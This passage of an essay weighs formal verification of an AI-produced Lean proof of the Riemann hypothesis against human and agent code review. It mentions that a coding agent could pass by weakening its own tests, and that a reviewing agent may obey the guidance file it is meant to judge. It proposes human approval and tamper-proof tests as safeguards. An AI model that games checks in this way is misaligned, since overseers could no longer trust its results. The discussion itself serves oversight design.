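In other words, every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers. A checker can't verify that this is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so a person has to compare the two, including the definition of $\zeta$.

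Buzzard's post on Xena shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem in Lean. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem is $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n \geq 3$. This compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because Lean will accept a valid proof of it even though it doesn't establish what was intended.

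Who wrote the statement also matters. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib well before anyone had a proof. The statement was therefore independent of the agent that proved it, unlike the access tests in the team plan, which the coding agent wrote for its own code.

People also had to check the assumptions. Lean lets a programmer declare something true without proof, and one such declaration could make the whole repository worthless. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), a list from Lean shows that the main theorems depend only on its three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had changed a Mathlib definition to make the theorem easier to prove.

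The repository proves five theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a related family. The communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis, but Rubinstein and Sutherland checked all five theorems. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* reports that two files contain the whole claim. One defines four of the statements, and the other proves all five by citing results from the remaining 175,185 files. A person could therefore read these two short files and the library definitions they use, and rely on the checkers for the rest.

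Other formal proofs require much more reading. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a proof of 43.1 million lines. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. Readers can also misjudge what a smaller repository proves. Among roughly 290 OpenAI mathematics papers that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

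### What the 76,000-line version changed

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. This compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein reports that the theorem statements are identical, so nobody had to vet them again. By the next day, it had passed a full compile, the check of its assumptions and six separate checkers.

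The rewrite made the proof smaller, faster to compile and easier to study, but the original was already correct. The shortest edition is also not the easiest to read, since Sernau's "readable" edition is longer, at about 300,000 lines. Reading even the compact edition would take more than 200 hours at ten seconds a line.

Understanding the proof is taking much longer than checking it. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI tools. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to 13 further claims, none of which it proves outright. Others have drawn maps of the proof, including *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the argument into 14 components. The guide and maps help people learn from the proof or build on it, but nobody needs them in order to know that the theorem is true.

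The mathematicians could ignore every difference between the two proofs because the statement being proved contained everything they needed the proof to establish. Software can rarely be replaced so cleanly, because its tests may not cover everything it needs to do. Suppose an agent rewrites the team plan in 3,000 lines of code that pass the same tests. If no test covers billing for the days before a member left, the new version may have dropped that billing.

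### Why most software has no such statement

It is tempting to ask agents for a proof that their code is correct, and for some parts of a program this is a good idea. The access rule looks simple enough:

$$\forall u, d: \quad \text{canOpen}(u, d) \implies \text{member}(u, \text{team}(d))$$

An agent might prove that only a team's members can open its documents, but the proof depends on how "member" is defined. If the agent defines a member as anyone with a row in the membership table, a checker will accept the proof even though removed members who still have rows can open the documents. The fault is then in the definition instead of the code, which makes it easier to find only if someone reads the definition.

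The rule is also incomplete, because a program that refuses access to everyone would satisfy it. Somebody must add that current members can open documents, and decide how to handle administrators, shared links and a page that was already open when the person left the team. Each addition to the specification gives people more to check.

Most of these difficulties don't arise with the Riemann hypothesis. Its meaning had been settled for over a century and didn't depend on anyone's preferences, and Mathlib supplied vetted definitions. A company has no comparable library for "member", "refund" or "active account", and the meanings of these words often differ between companies. Some requirements, such as that an invitation email not sound rude, have no useful formal version.

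A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what people want. For example, it could show that the program charges per member as specified, even if the founder wanted to charge per team. Customers also change their minds, so the specification may need to change. Proofs about software also depend on assumptions about the outside world, such as that the payment company's system behaves as documented.

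### Human and agent reviewers compared

Without such a statement, Monperrus's proposal depends on how well agents review ordinary code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and agent reviewers in 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code, taken from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025.

A language model sorted the opening comments by purpose, and its labels agreed well with a researcher's on a sample. More than 95% of agents' comments suggested improvements to the code or pointed out defects. People more often asked questions to understand the change. Such questions made up 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. One person asked, "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" In another 4% to 6% of comments, people shared knowledge, such as where to find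 the project's existing way of doing something.

Developers also adopted a much larger share of people's explicit code suggestions:

| | Human reviewers | Agent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Approximate number adopted | 14,500 | 14,600 |

The agents look better in the last row, which is calculated from the other two, than in the percentages. They contributed as many adopted suggestions as people did, though developers also had to deal with about 73,400 agent suggestions that they did not adopt. In a sample of rejected agent suggestions, 28.7% were wrong. For another 24.0%, the developer had fixed the problem differently, so those comments may well have been useful.

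Monperrus could fairly reply that the data ends in November 2025 and that agents have improved greatly since. Adoption also measures what developers accepted, not which serious faults reviewers found. The study has very little data on the arrangement Monperrus proposes. An agent reviewed agent-written code in only 928 conversations, and in 872 of those it reviewed its own code, which leaves 56 with an independent reviewing agent.

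Understanding and knowledge transfer are harder to dismiss. Monperrus replies that agents can explain any change on demand, and the paper suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace the informal conversations that would disappear. That could work if companies set aside the time. But an explanation on demand helps only a developer who thinks to ask for it. When a reviewer asks why removed members keep a database row, the question may also lead the developer to reconsider the design. An agent can ask such questions too, but someone who knows what the company wants has to answer them.

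### Files that tell agents what to do

The least favorable result for reviewing agents comes from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026). The paper examined 2,870 pull requests that changed files used to guide coding agents, such as AGENTS.md, and found that more than 70% received no substantive review of those changes.

They then collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised in 446 pull requests and had three agents review the same changes with access to the full repository. Two human judges counted a concern as recovered only if they could quote a passage in which the agent raised the same point.

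| Reviewing agent | Human concerns recovered |
|---|---|
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4-pro | 3.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 1.3% |
| All three together | 6.9% |

About a third of the concerns (648) were about something missing, such as a prerequisite or an example, and the best agent found only 27 of them. One agent praised a file's account of the folder structure, which a person had criticised for mentioning a folder that didn't exist.

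Yang and colleagues argue that these files have no "oracle", or automatic test of whether a rule is true, necessary or up to date. The reviewing agent may also load the file under review as its own instructions and obey the rules it should be judging. An obvious precaution is to have the agent take its instructions from the version before the change.

The percentages probably understate the agents' ability. The agents got no credit for valid concerns that people hadn't raised. The benchmark also has no human baseline, and a second person might repeat few of the first person's comments too. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters, so better prompts might help. Two agents called Java 25 the latest long-term-support version, which the researchers treated as made up. But Java 25 has been a long-term-support release since September 2025, so the agents may have applied later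 knowledge to an older change.

Monperrus's strongest reply is that guidance files are a special case and that agents review source code much better. Yang and colleagues agree, citing a benchmark on which single tools recovered 20% to 32% of known problems and another on which the best reached 73% to 77%. Review by exception can also handle guidance files by requiring a person to approve every change to them. Since 69% of the pull requests also changed other files, the page would have to show the guidance file separately so that the reviewer doesn't miss it.

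Ordinary code, like guidance files, raises some questions that have no oracle. For example, a compiler can't check whether a feature should exist or whether a company should charge per team.

The code benchmark also weakens the case for relying on several agents to agree. Four tools together recovered 41.5% of the problems. If each of them recovered at least 20% and their misses were independent, the four should have recovered at least

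$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$$

The shortfall suggests that the tools tend to miss the same problems, perhaps because some are hard for any current model. If so, adding more reviewers of the same kind would help less than giving one of them a new test or a requirement it lacked.

### What a person would still need to see

If nobody reads the code, people need to see the claims it is supposed to satisfy. For the team plan, the page could state that the company charges per team and that removed members lose access at once, and define "member" in plain words. It should also list the decisions that no requirement covered. A founder could review most of this without knowing how to program.

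A person should also approve any change to the checks, because otherwise an agent could pass by weakening a test. In the Riemann case, the community kept the statement in a separate file and compared the library with its official copy. A company could similarly keep its acceptance tests where the coding agent can't edit them, and require human approval for changes to those tests, the guidance files or the risk thresholds.

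The results should distinguish a pass from a check that never finished. Sutherland's table for the Lean proof does this well. It lists several checks as "running" because they hadn't finished when it was published, and two older checkers as "declined", with the reason that they didn't support one of the proof's features. A single green tick on the team plan would hide that no test covers a removed member.

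When a change is sent to a person, the page should explain why and provide a way to test the doubtful behaviour. Sending the developer 6,000 lines marked "high risk" would again leave them with too much code to read.

People would also need to examine some changes that the system had approved without them, chosen at random, because the exceptions can't show how many faults got through elsewhere. If a developer checks $n$ random changes thoroughly and finds no serious fault, the 95% upper limit on the share with such a fault is

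$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a developer checked 300 changes and found no faults, the upper limit on the share of faulty changes would be about 1%. If the developer's check finds only half of the faults, the limit is about 2%. At 25 changes a week, collecting that sample would take 12 weeks, and the company would have to start again if it switched to a substantially different agent.
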